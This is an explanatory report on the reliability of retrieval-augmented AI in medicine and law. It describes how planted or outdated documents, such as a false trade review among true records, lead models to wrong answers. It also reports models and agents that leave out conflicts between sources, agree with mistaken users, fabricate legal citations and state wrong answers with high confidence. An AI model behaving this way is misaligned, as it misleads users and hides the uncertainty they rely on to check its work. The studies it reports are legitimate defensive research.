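The false passages in these experiments are artificial, but real documents often go out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules changed in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. For example, doctors once routinely recommended vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures, but official guidance later withdrew or narrowed that advice. The researchers counted how often one outdated document turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

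GPT-5.5, released in 2026, lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, or 89%. That may be close to a worst case, because in many of the study's tests, models were told to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. In two small open models, adding this instruction to the document increased the share of correct medical answers lost from 30% to 66% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 37% to 75% for Qwen2.5 7B. Telling a model to rely on its documents can reduce unsupported claims, as earlier experiments showed, but it also gives outdated documents more influence.

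Ignoring documents isn't safe either. Without retrieval, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question about medical advice that had changed years before, but only 87% of those about recent changes, and Qwen2.5 7B answered only 61% of the recent ones correctly. When given current documents, six open models corrected 97 to 100% of their errors.

A model that always follows its documents will be right about as often as the documents are current. For Claude Opus 4.5, following the documents would beat memory on recent changes only if more than 87% of them were current. For Qwen2.5 7B, 61% would be enough. No fixed rule for trusting documents suits both models, or even one model on both old and recent changes. Training a model to resist bad passages can also make it reject good ones, a problem that *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts* (2026)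 calls the trust–resistance dilemma.

A model's memory can contain both an outdated and a newer version of a fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four open models sometimes gave the outdated answer although they could produce the newer one. Adding a date to the question produced the newer answer in 61 to 81% of these cases.

Preferring the newest source doesn't reliably resolve a disagreement, because a publication date doesn't show when older advice stopped applying. In 50 of their cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was still valid in one version and out of date in the other. The share of answers giving the old advice should have fallen by 100 percentage points between the two versions, but it fell by 12 points for Qwen2.5 72B and 14 for Llama 3.1 70B. When the prompt included a sentence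 saying when the old advice had stopped applying, the drops were 100 and 94 points.

Large models can therefore use an expiry date if the system supplies one. Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher. Even with accurate dates, this reduced the rate of overturned answers by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and with wrong dates it could favour the outdated document.

### One false summary among true records

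A model that does its own research can look for more evidence when sources disagree. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested whether models do so, using 100 tasks whose answers had to be worked out from several records. One task was to find which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records pointed to Brindle Components, but no document stated this directly. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking trade review that named another company, Orison Fabrication.

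| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

When the false document was present, every search by GPT-5.4 also found at least one true record. But the model searched less, 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. Given all the records and the false document directly in its context, it got 91 of the 100 tasks right. The model could usually resolve the conflict, but it tended to stop searching once it had a ready-made answer.

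A general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 in one set of runs. A more specific instruction to check summaries against the underlying records raised the score to 67, but the people who wrote that instruction knew what kind of trap to expect. The source's apparent authority also mattered. When the false answer came from a trade review, GPT-5.4 accepted it on 84% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. The rate was 83% for an official audit report and 54% for an anonymous forum post.

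These tasks are harder than most searches because only the false answer is stated outright. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 tasks right. The tenant may well face the harder version. A web page might state a wrong deadline in one sentence, while the model would have to work out the right one from a statute, its exceptions and the date her lease ended.

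### The disagreement that the reader never sees

These errors would do less harm if the answer mentioned that the sources conflict. A reader who sees two dates can check them, but a single fluent sentence gives the reader no reason to check. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) points out that joining all the passages into one prompt can hide whether the sources agree.

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, pairs of documents with incompatible answers. In one pair, the first *Pokémon* game came out in 1996 according to one document and in 1989 according to the other. The prompt told the model to describe any disagreement before answering, but the model replied only that the game came out in 1989. The model mentioned the conflict in 35% of 1,500 responses to this kind of prompt.

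The researchers could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal activity which document it was using (AUROC 0.99). A different pattern, in a later layer, was associated with mentioning the conflict. In 109 cases where the model had ignored the instruction, they strengthened that pattern along with another that discouraged one-sided answers. The model then acknowledged the conflict in 46 of these cases. Choosing a source and reporting a disagreement therefore seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this model, so improving one may not improve the other.

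The requested format can also keep a model from warning that its sources disagree. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models read texts containing two conflicting answers and were told to reply with only a full name. They almost always gave one name and left out the other. Removing the instruction helped, but the models still missed most of the conflicts.

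*Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a study of contradictions in tax problems, used an even stricter format with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models could answer only with a number or a blank, so they could abstain but could not explain what was wrong.

Models that act on a user's behalf may not mention that their sources conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave open models instructions that conflicted with a user's stored preferences. The models stated the conflict in 5% of 1,383 runs, stopped to ask in 6%, and disclosed nothing in the other 89%.

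Common measures of factual accuracy can miss disagreement between sources, because they count a claim as supported if any one source supports it. Liu and colleagues instead compare each claim with every source separately, and report the share of claims that some sources support and others contradict. They had GPT-5.4 Mini write 100 short reports from conflicting web pages, and this share was 51.3%. Asking for caution and balance reduced it to 50.4%, and detailed rules about attributing claims to 50.2%.

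Those figures probably understate how much the instructions helped. If a report states that one source recommends something and another advises against it, the measure can split this into two claims and count both as conflicting, even though the report disclosed the disagreement. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) notes that most earlier research measured only which source a model chose, so there is limited evidence on whether models disclose disagreements.

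Training a separate detector looks more promising than changing the prompt. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained a small classifier to use a model's internal activity to label the evidence as enough to answer, too little, or contradictory. The classifier was right up to 91% of the time and reduced false answers by up to 75% compared with the best prompt. A system could use the classifier's output to decide whether to answer, abstain or show the reader both sides.

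Pointing out the conflicts to the model can also help. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, check their answers against each source, and then answer again. On questions where this check found a conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. But the check treats all sources as equally reliable. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then changed its answer because most of the retrieved pages wrongly stated that chewing it was illegal too.

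## Legal research tools

Lawyers can buy research tools that search a publisher's own database of court decisions and statutes and link each answer to its sources. Such a database should contain fewer false pages than the open web. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company had published evidence for its claim, so Magesh and colleagues tested their products.

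### 202 questions chosen in advance

The researchers registered their questions with an outside organisation in March 2024, before running the test, so that they couldn't choose questions after seeing which ones the products got wrong.

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a lawsuit against an airline over a fatal plane crash? |
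| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In one group of states, must an employer accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case holds that a pedestrian who blocks the sun from solar panels can be guilty of theft? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a particular 1994 case? |

They gave the questions to two products, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, and to GPT-4, which answered without retrieval and was instructed to cite cases and avoid hedging.

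People marked every answer by hand as accurate (correct and grounded), hallucinated (incorrect or misgrounded) or incomplete. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined, didn't address the question, or gave a correct answer without citing sources. A single false statement was enough to make an answer hallucinated. To check the marking, another person marked 48 answers without seeing the original marks, and agreed with 85.4% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

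κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was 0.77, which is good for legal questions. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the answers. The raters still disagreed on one answer in seven, so small differences between products don't mean much.

### The retest and the results

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, because the company had refused three requests for access to its main research product, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI searches articles by the company's own lawyers, not the full body of cases and statutes, so a critic could fairly object that it was the wrong product to judge the company by.

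After the first results came out, Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to the Westlaw product. They ran the same questions on it in May 2024, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

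Lexis+ AI and the two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, all hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But much of the Thomson Reuters products' advantage came from answering fewer questions. Magesh and colleagues found that when these two did answer directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 45% of Ask Practical Law AI's.

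Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. The extra length created more chances for a false claim.

LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the test and said it promised only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations, "not perfection". That claim depends on a narrow definition of hallucination, which LexisNexis describes as a made-up citation, case or fact that sounds plausible. The definition doesn't clearly cover a real case cited for something it didn't decide. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question and still have "hallucination-free" citations in this sense.

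The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates don't estimate how often lawyers saw errors in everyday use. The rates are also for products from spring 2024, which relied on much weaker models than those available now. But the kinds of error are still worth studying, because they come from features of legal writing that haven't changed.

### A real case cited for a rule it had abolished

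One of Lexis+ AI's answers concerned drivers in California who can't show identification. According to the answer, police may search the places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet, even without a warrant. It described a case called *Arturo D.*, in which the court had allowed such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*. *Lopez* is a real case, but it overruled *Arturo D.* The error probably arose like this:

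1. The search found *Lopez*, which was the right case to find.
2. A court that overrules an earlier decision normally describes it first. The *Lopez* opinion therefore contains sentences that set out the old rule, and these closely match a question about searching for identification.
3. The model restated the old rule as current law. Either it didn't receive the part of the opinion that abolished the rule, or it received that part and didn't use it.
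4. The tool added a link to *Lopez*. The link works, so a lawyer who checks only that the case exists finds nothing wrong.

The researchers could see which documents each product had retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so nobody outside LexisNexis can tell which explanation in step 3 is right. Either way, a defence lawyer who trusted the answer might not challenge a search, even though the cited case could have helped the challenge succeed.

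Several other errors had a similar origin. A court opinion contains many statements the court doesn't endorse, including the parties' arguments, the lower court's reasoning and laws the court strikes down. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the case that struck it down. Westlaw credited a court with recognising players' rights to their digital creations in the game *Second Life*, when the court had only described an announcement by the game's owner. In answer to a question about repaying a fraudulent loan, Westlaw cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held.

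The researchers compared the retrieved documents with the answers to identify what contributed to each hallucination. The columns add up to more than 100% because a hallucination could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply (wrong place, court or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
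| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, which often found suitable documents and then misread them.

Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything, which made the error harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product wrote its answer first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw's own database flagged as bad law. If so, the claim stayed in the answer without the flagged citation that would have warned a lawyer.

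Checking an answer against its own citations isn't always enough, because the answer may omit the case that changes the law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should consider both the authorities a system retrieved and those it left out. Otherwise, a system can look grounded while relying on a source from the wrong date or the wrong court.

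### Eight systems, two bodies of law

A more recent study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), used newer models and measured errors claim by claim. It tested eight systems built at the University of Luxembourg, pairing each of four models with two search methods: BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which compares embeddings. The newest model was GPT-5, from August 2025.

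The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert checked them. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and compared them with the reference answer and the retrieved passages.

The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. The "strict" rates are meant to count only claims that contradict the evidence, not those that merely lack support.

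| Search and model | GDPR | GDPR, strict | Civil code | Civil code, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keywords, GPT-5 | 20.1 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Keywords, GPT-4 | 30.9 | 14.7 | 15.5 | 20.8 |
| Keywords, Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 20.8 | 41.1 | 27.9 |
| Keywords, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 20.8 | 45.8 | 24.4 |
| Embeddings, GPT-5 | 36.2 | 5.3 | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| Embeddings, GPT-4 | 20.1 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
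| Embeddings, Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| Embeddings, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 24.1 | 32.1 | 27.9 |

By the ordinary rates, GPT-5 with keyword search did best overall, while the small Llama model, at its worst, included a hallucinated claim in nearly half of its answers. These systems searched only one law at a time, so they couldn't make some of the errors in the Stanford study, such as citing a case from the wrong state.

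### How small error rates add up

GPT-5 with keyword search got only 1.5% of its claims about the GDPR wrong, but a fifth of its answers contained an error because each answer made about 18 claims. The chance of at least one error in 18 claims is 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24%, by the same calculation as for the tenant's eight-claim answer. The table compares such predictions with the GDPR results.

| Search and model | Claims per answer | Wrong claims | Predicted answers with an error | Actual |
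| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keywords, GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| Embeddings, GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% |
| Keywords, GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 33% | 30.9% |
| Embeddings, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 60% | 48.3% |

In the first two rows, GPT-4 made errors twice as often per claim, but its answers were so much shorter that the same share of them contained an error. Counting by claim, a vendor could truthfully advertise the first system as 98.5% accurate, even though one in five of its answers contained an error.

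The prediction is too high for Llama, and slightly too high for GPT-5, because errors tend to occur together. Of GPT-5's 149 answers with keyword search, 119 had no hallucinated claims, 15 had one, 11 had two and four had three or more. A lawyer may find a single error in an otherwise sound answer harder to notice than several.

### Strict rates that exceed the ordinary ones

In five of the 16 comparisons, the strict rate is higher than the ordinary one. This shouldn't be possible if the strict rate counts only the worst of the same errors. Das and colleagues don't explain it, but their earlier paper, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), suggests a reason. It divides each system's claims into groups, and the ordinary rate per claim is the same as the share in the last group. These are the figures for GPT-5 with keyword search:

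| Claim | GDPR | Civil code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the reference answer | 49.6% | 66.4% |
| Doesn't match it, but a retrieved passage supports the claim | 48.9% | 32.4% |
| Neither matches nor has support | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The ordinary rate therefore excludes the middle row. Many claims in that row are probably true details that the reference answer left out, but it would also include claims that accurately repeat a provision that doesn't apply to the question. The strict rate can exceed the ordinary rate if it includes middle-row claims that contradict the reference answer. On this reading, the ordinary rate leaves out much of what went wrong in the *Lopez* answer, where a retrieved document did contain the rule.

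More seriously, the strict rates are too unreliable to rank the systems, because the checker is very bad at recognising contradictions. A legal expert labelled 453 claims about the GDPR and found seven that contradicted the law's text. The checker found one of the seven and wrongly labelled nearly 40 other claims as contradictions. On the civil code, it found eight of 24 contradictions and wrongly flagged 25 other claims.

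The earlier paper also shows that better retrieval doesn't always produce a better answer. With GPT-5, keyword search found passages supporting 86% of the facts in the GDPR reference answers, compared with 65% for embeddings. But only 49.6% of GPT-5's claims matched the reference answers with keyword search, compared with 59.5% with embeddings. GPT-5 made almost twice as many claims with keyword search, and many of them went beyond what the question asked. Those extra claims weren't necessarily false, but a lawyer would have to check them. On the civil code, the better search gave slightly better answers.

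### Questions that assume something false

People without legal training often misunderstand the law, and their questions can contain those mistakes. The tenant might ask, "Since oral leases have the same six-year limit, when does mine run out?" A good answer first has to correct her assumption about oral leases.

One of the Luxembourg questions was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR doesn't require this, but many of the systems answered as if it did. Search can make this worse, because it may return passages about assessments and registries, and probably none of them will mention that the requirement doesn't exist.

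Only 13 of the benchmark's 317 questions had a false premise, eight on the GDPR and five on the civil code. With keyword search, GPT-5 made no errors on these 13, while Mixtral made errors on all five civil code questions. Because there are only five, a single error changes the error rate on them by 20 percentage points.

A larger set of questions showed that those results were misleading. A legal expert outside the research team wrote 142 new questions, including 26 with false premises about the GDPR and, judging by the percentages, 31 with false premises about the civil code. On the false-premise questions, GPT-5 with keyword search made errors in 30.8% of its answers about the GDPR and 32.3% of those about the civil code, compared with 11.5% and 6.5% for GPT-4 with embeddings.

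The overall ranking changed too. On all the expert's questions, GPT-5 with keyword search had errors in 22.5% of GDPR answers and 33.8% of civil code answers, compared with 4.2% and 8.5% for GPT-4 with embeddings. Das and colleagues conclude that the new questions confirm their main findings. The results do support their finding that Llama was the weakest model, but not their finding about which system was best.

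The Stanford results were more encouraging, with the commercial products more accurate on the 22 false-premise questions than on any other kind. When a question relied on an outdated view of the time limit for suing over retaliation against whistleblowers, Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the amended statute. But the marking was more lenient on false-premise questions, because a tool got credit for saying that it had found no relevant sources. Lexis+ AI also didn't correct every false premise. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that another judge had decided.

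### A claim of almost no fabrication

*Reliability by design* (Dantart, 2026) reports that good engineering nearly eliminates these errors. The study gave 12 models 75 drafting tasks based on Spanish criminal cases, such as writing a ground of appeal. Each model did every task from memory, with basic retrieval, and with an advanced system. The advanced system used an embedding model trained on Spanish legal texts, reordered the search results, and prompted the model to extract claims from the sources before writing. Three experienced lawyers marked the results.

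| Condition | False citations | Fabricated facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From memory | 26.8% | 15.6% |
| Basic retrieval | 8.3% | 6.1% |
| Advanced retrieval | 0.046% | 0.03% |

The study counts a citation as false if the source doesn't exist, is given the wrong court or date, or is real but doesn't support the argument. A fabricated fact is a statement about the case that the case file doesn't support. The low figures therefore don't come from counting only invented cases. But the study counts errors per citation and per factual claim, whereas Magesh and colleagues count answers with any error. At an error rate of 8.3% per citation, a document with ten citations would have a 58% chance of containing at least one false one. Neither measure covers a document that cites real cases properly but omits the one that decides the matter.

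The figures for advanced retrieval are also open to doubt. A breakdown by model gives false citation rates between 0.11% and 0.19%, which can't average 0.046%. The same breakdown describes its data as having "simulated empirical variability" but doesn't make clear what was simulated. It also gives GPT-5.2 a false citation rate of 1.1% on its worst task. GPT-5.2 wrote only one document per task in each condition, so even with a single false citation, that document would need about 90 citations to have a rate that low, which seems unlikely for one ground of appeal.

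The comparison between answering from memory and using basic retrieval is more plausible, because it agrees with other research. Without documents, invention was the most common error, at 48.1% of errors. With basic retrieval, invention fell to 2.5% of errors, and in 75.3% the model misrepresented a real source. Other researchers need to replicate the near-zero rates before a law firm relies on them.

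### Real provisions, wrong claims

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that newer models misuse real sources more often than they invent them. Of the 5,140 citations to Colombian legal provisions that 15 models gave, 1.6% were to provisions that didn't exist and 45.2% were to real provisions that didn't support the claim. Checking only whether each provision existed would have caught about one in 30 of the faulty citations. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, compared with 23.1% for the weakest model.

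The wrong provision is often close to the right one. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) asked models about the GDPR and Saudi Arabia's data protection law. Of the 90 fabricated citations, 82 concerned the Saudi law. For answerable questions about that law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common mistake was to be off by one article. The models also cited a few articles repeatedly for unrelated questions. One would expect this from a model that has learned roughly what a statute contains but not exactly where.

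Asking the models how confident they were didn't help identify fabricated citations. Their stated confidence in these citations averaged 91% and was at least 80% for nine out of ten of them, so a filter that removed answers below 80% would have missed most of them.

*LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested models on recalling and checking case citations without access to documents. Telling the models to abstain when unsure reduced confident fabrication, but it didn't make them cite the right case more often.

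### Citations in court

Some fabricated citations end up in court documents when nobody checks them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) combined original research with public records and found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. The number has grown every year. A fabricated citation doesn't show whether the tool that produced it used retrieval, so these filings are weak evidence of how often products like Lexis+ AI fail.

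Better models haven't solved the problem. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and they cite less famous cases, which take longer to check.

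Judges have responded with sanctions, dismissals and, in some places, rules that require people to disclose their use of AI. Dantart reports that Spain's Constitutional Court sanctioned a lawyer in 2024 for citing 19 decisions that didn't exist. In February 2025, a federal judge in Indiana wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", but harsher ones haven't stopped it either. Some orders, including one from a federal court in Kansas in February 2026, describe lawyers blaming a lack of time for not checking what the AI had written.

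Looking up a citation catches only some errors. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors in real filings into five types and tested whether AI could find them. They altered some of the citations in excerpts from briefs written before 2022 and added case descriptions written by earlier models. The checking system could search a legal database and the web, and it kept a running record of which citations it had confirmed.

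| Error | What it takes to catch it | Share GPT-5 found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case doesn't exist | Looking up the reference | Over 80% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | Looking up the reference | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | An edition with official page numbers | 52.8% |
| The quotation isn't in the case | Searching the text of the opinion | 95.2% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | Reading and understanding the opinion | 83.2% |

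These figures make GPT-5 look more useful than it was, because only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a real error. A law clerk using it would waste time checking sound citations. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, flagged real errors more reliably (76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one). But it found only 62.8% of the errors, so a clerk using it would miss more than a third of the bad citations.

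Even a failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is invented. The test included 132 genuine citations that returned no result in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% because it usually looked for the case elsewhere before deciding.

Finding a cited case does not show that it supports the claim. In a Pennsylvania case, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that someone suing over embarrassing statements must show exactly what was said and where it came from. The case exists and the reference was correct, but the opinion contains no such rule. Discovering this requires reading the opinion, and someone without legal training might still be unsure after reading it.

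People who represent themselves account for a growing share of the filings with fabricated citations. Many don't know that AI can invent cases, and they usually can't afford the databases that lawyers use. In Canada, a free public database covers nearly all court decisions since 2001, and one tribunal noted that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". The tenant may have no equally complete database, and a search would only show whether the case is real. If a chatbot cited a real case about written leases to support its six-year deadline, she would have to read the opinion and know that the type of lease matters to see that the case didn't apply to her.

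## Clinical questions and missing evidence

Doctors often have to decide with an incomplete history or before a test result is back. A model that advises them should become less confident when information is missing. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 (2025) and four older models do this, using 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

### Warnings that change nothing in the question

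Every model answered each question four times, once as written and three times with increasingly strong warnings. The mildest warning was that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest was that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis, with an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain. The table compares the results, in percent, without a warning and with the strongest one. The last column is the share of all answers that were wrong and had a stated confidence above the 80% threshold.

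| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | Confidently wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 82.8 → 83.6 | 80.9 → 79.8 | 3.4 → 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 → 80.4 | 90.9 → 89.5 | 18.0 → 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6 → 68.2 | 90.1 → 86.0 | 24.8 → 16.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0 → 75.0 | 90.8 → 89.5 | 22.2 → 21.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8 → 49.6 | 98.7 → 97.1 | 49.8 → 49.2 |

GPT-5 was slightly underconfident and the other four were overconfident. Mistral was wrong half the time and highly confident in nearly every wrong answer.

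The warnings in this experiment were false. Nothing had been removed from the questions, and the same option was still correct. Accuracy barely changed, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should barely have changed either. Tahermazandarani and colleagues count it as a failure that confidence hardly fell as the warnings got stronger, but GPT-5 did roughly what it should have done. The two GPT-4o models, which were too confident to begin with, made fewer confident errors after the strongest warning. The experiment is good evidence that older models were overconfident on exam questions, but it doesn't show how any model responds to a patient history with real gaps.

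### Removing the right answer

In the other experiment, "insufficient information" took the place of the correct option, and any other choice counted as a hallucination.

| Model | Abstained | Chose a wrong option | Average stated confidence | Confidently wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 61.8 | 86.3 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8 | 63.2 | 87.1 | 42.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8 | 76.2 | 99.8 | 76.0 |
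| GPT-5 | 19.2 | 80.8 | 69.1 | 18.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6 | 84.4 | 97.0 | 82.8 |

(The paper puts LLaMA's wrong choices at 79.8%, which can't be right, because it is lower than the share that were confidently wrong. The 84.4% here is simply what remains after the abstentions.)

A random choice among four options would land on the new one, "insufficient information", 25% of the time. GPT-5 and LLaMA chose it less often than that, so they seem to have avoided it. They may have had good reason, because removing an option doesn't remove any information from the case. Suppose a question describes fever and a pain that began around the navel and moved to the lower right of the abdomen, and the options are appendicitis, gastritis, a kidney stone and hepatitis. If "insufficient information" replaces appendicitis, the history still points to appendicitis. All four options are then false, and the accurate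 response, "none of these", isn't on the list.

A model that recognises the disease has to choose among four wrong answers, and it might well pick the closest disease. This could explain why GPT-5, the most accurate model on the intact questions, abstained only half as often as GPT-4o. To check this, researchers would have to repeat the test with "none of the above" as the option, or delete findings from the case and leave the options unchanged.

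The confidence figures are easier to interpret, because a model shouldn't be confident in a wrong disease, whatever its reason for choosing it. GPT-5's average confidence was 12 points lower than on the intact questions, and fewer than a quarter of its wrong answers were highly confident. GPT-4o's average was only about five points lower, and more than two thirds of its wrong answers were highly confident. So GPT-5 was worse at abstaining but better at expressing doubt, although its average confidence of 69% was still far too high given that it chose a wrong disease four times out of five.

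### Where medical retrieval loses evidence

Retrieval is supposed to supply facts that a model lacks. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) followed the evidence from the search to the finished answer. They used 100 questions that patients had asked on an online consultation service and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question had a list of "must-have statements", the facts that an adequate answer has to include, with 1,924 statements in total.

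A standard medical search program retrieved 16 passages per question from research articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered every question with and without the passages, citing sources. Eighteen medical students and doctors then made over 80,000 judgements about the passages, citations and answers.

The largest loss of evidence occurred during the search. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages supported even one must-have statement, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages did. Together, the passages covered 53.6% of the must-have statements for patients' questions and 27.8% for exam questions. A similarity search can miss the finding that distinguishes one disease from another, because that finding may not resemble the question. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the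 comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

For comparison, GPT-4o's answers included roughly 60% of the must-have facts when it had no documents. The retrieved passages therefore contained less of the required information than the model produced from memory.

GPT-4o then cited only about half of the relevant passages the search had found, and Llama cited just over a quarter. Of the retrieved passages the models cited, just over 40% were relevant, about twice the rate expected from citing at random. GPT-4o's cited passages covered 30.6% of the must-have statements, and Llama's covered 22.1%. About a third of Llama's references didn't come from the retrieved passages, and when the researchers looked up a sample of these, they couldn't confirm the existence of 77%.

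The last losses occurred when the models wrote their answers. The table shows the share of must-have statements included in the answers, without and with documents, broken down by what had happened to the supporting evidence.

| Supporting evidence | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 → 66.8 | 51.9 → 57.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 → 58.8 | 52.0 → 50.7 |
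| Not retrieved | 58.1 → 56.4 | 46.7 → 39.4 |

Retrieved documents made the answers more complete only when the search found the evidence and the model cited it. In other cases, the models left out facts that they had stated from memory without the documents.

Retrieval also made the answers less accurate. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Irrelevant passages seem to be part of the reason. Llama's statements were correct 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% of the time when they cited an irrelevant one. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited had used that dose to measure how the body processes the drug and hadn't examined which dose was safest.

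GPT-4o's six-point drop is only 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were factual, so the true effect could be smaller.

### Two repairs

Kim and colleagues then tried to improve the search by having the model answer from memory first and using its reasoning as the search query. If the reasoning includes a likely disease, the search can find passages about that disease even if the question doesn't mention it. They also tried to improve the selection by training a small model on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. When it removed all of them, the main model answered without documents.

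The table shows how much ordinary and repaired retrieval changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model answering from memory. The exam questions come from five public tests, and the difficult cases from a series in the medical journal *JAMA*.

| Model | Exam questions: ordinary | Repaired | *JAMA* cases: ordinary | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
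| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

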